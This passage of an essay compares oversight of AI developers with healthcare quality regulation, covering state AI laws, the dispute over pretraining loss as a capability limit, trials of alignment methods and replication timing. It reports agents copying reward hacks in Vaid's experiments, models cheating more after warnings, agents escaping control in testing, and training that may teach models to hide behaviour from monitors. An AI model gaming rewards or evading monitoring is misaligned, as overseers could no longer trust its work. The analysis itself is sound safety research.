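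State laws go further. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California's SB 53 has required large developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to produce safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will go beyond both by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

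The fines are modest. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the law covers, whereas Medicare can cut a doctor's payments by 9%. Publicity and lawsuits may matter more. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing.

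None of these duties requires a particular alignment method. That is sensible while the evidence for most methods is thin, because a legal requirement would be even harder to withdraw than a hospital quality measure. The danger is that developers will comply only on paper, as Ontario hospitals probably did with surgical checklists. Audits could help if auditors look at training records as well as documents. An auditor might, for example, have caught the error that let a scoring system see some of Claude's private reasoning.

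It will be hard to tell whether the state laws work. They begin on different dates, but the same few companies serve every state, so no unaffected group exists for comparison. Congress could also override them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than no law at all, because it would have overridden so much state law.

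### The dispute over perplexity

Limits on progress could influence AI companies more than fines. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on shared limits on capability and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. A company would need working monitoring methods before it could train a stronger model. The proposal depends on a measure of capability, and the argument over that measure is also relevant to any safety score tied to a reward or penalty.

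Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining and before any later training. Laboratories usually report its logarithm, called the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A lower loss means better prediction. The Rupture Brief gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the model gave to the correct next fragment of text rose from 37% to 47%. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since.

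*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing these figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but listed three drawbacks of using loss as the measure.

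- It misses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet scored 127 and 142.5 on a broad index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- It is easy to game. A company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the finished model is just as strong.
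- It could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment.

The third drawback is the same multitask problem that pay-for-performance has, since companies under a limit on pretraining would put their effort into the stage that has no limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds Kaplan's point that companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

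Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss and other measurements, so the first drawback counts more against a limit on loss alone than against his plan. The gaming problem is harder to answer because each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can't compare the levels or easily check them. English hospitals created a similar problem when each chose how to look for infections. Kaplan would also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He raised the possibility of evaluators who work inside the companies, along with independent testers. The two companies compete and have an interest in where a limit falls, which is another reason to have somebody else do the measuring.

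For alignment methods, this suggests tying rewards to several measures that outsiders run and keeping some test items secret. If scores on those measures rose as much as the company's own scores, that would be evidence of success.

### Trials inside training and deployment

Random assignment costs less in AI than in a hospital. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on six frontier models with 20,111 agents. When agents saw a teammate's cheat that a reviewer had accepted, 94% of them cheated too. When only the label was changed from accepted to rejected, most agents still copied the cheat. This suggests that catching a cheat through monitoring may not stop it from spreading.

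In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents that share their work resemble each other, as patients of one clinic do, so a trial should assign a method to whole teams. Otherwise the untreated agents will affect the treated ones.

To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in cheating from 4% to 2%, such a trial needs about 1,140 independent runs of each version, roughly nine times what the public tracker seems to use per model. Detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 47,000 runs of each version. Few outside testers can afford that many, but a company whose own staff use its agents all day could collect them in routine work. This would also avoid some of the consent questions that arise with customers.

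To test a training method, a company might train one model with it and one without, then test each 10,000 times. This would measure the difference between the two models very precisely, but the difference could come from chance events in training rather than the method. The trial has only two units, the two models, like a comparison of two clinics with 10,000 patients each. The remedy is to repeat the training several times with and without the method, probably on smaller models, and then confirm the result once at full scale.

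Anthropic's comparisons of ethical training data on an older Claude model are the closest documented examples inside a company. Anthropic has also deliberately trained a reward-seeking version of Claude, according to *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*. AI labs have an advantage here, because no hospital could give patients a disease to see whether its tests detect the disease.

A hybrid design would also measure how much computing power a method uses, whether it makes the model less useful or interferes with other training steps, and how much work it takes to redo for the next model. As a hypothetical example, a method that needs three weeks of an engineer's time per model would take 18 weeks a year at a company that trains six models a year. Training teams need this information before they adopt a method, and an alignment paper that reports only the drop in misbehaviour doesn't provide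 it.

Researchers have good reason to ask about implementation early. A training idea that did very well on small models produced no significant gain in Anthropic's production system, and checking compatibility at the start could save months of refinement. But studying how to spread a method before anyone knows that it works would be a mistake, a caution that also applies to hybrid designs in medicine. Researchers can test whether hybrid studies speed adoption, because companies' published documents show which methods they later used.

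### When to wait for replication

Laboratories can withdraw a method quickly, which favours adopting it early over waiting for a second trial. But the loss from waiting may be small. If a company tests a method on the new model between pretraining and release, users lose nothing unless the test delays the launch. If it waits until two months after release, and the model is in use for six months, it loses a third of the method's benefit for that model.

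Whether to wait for a test before deploying a method depends more on how the method could fail than on how long the test takes. When an added instruction or an extra monitor fails, it usually has no effect, and the company can remove it in a day. In that case, waiting is worse than acting, especially when current agents are already causing incidents. Even then, there is reason to run a quick test first, because four models cheated more after Kouremetis's warning.

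Methods that could teach a model to hide its behaviour, such as training against a monitor or against the model's chain of thought, need replication on newer models before they go into production. If such a method failed, it would still appear to work, as encainide did when it suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. Replication should use measures that played no part in the training, such as scenarios from an outside tester.

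Companies have shown they can wait when they are worried enough. Anthropic paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning in 2026, and The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI" in the words of its leaders. A company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals that carry on, so an agreement between companies matters most for the methods that need the longest tests.
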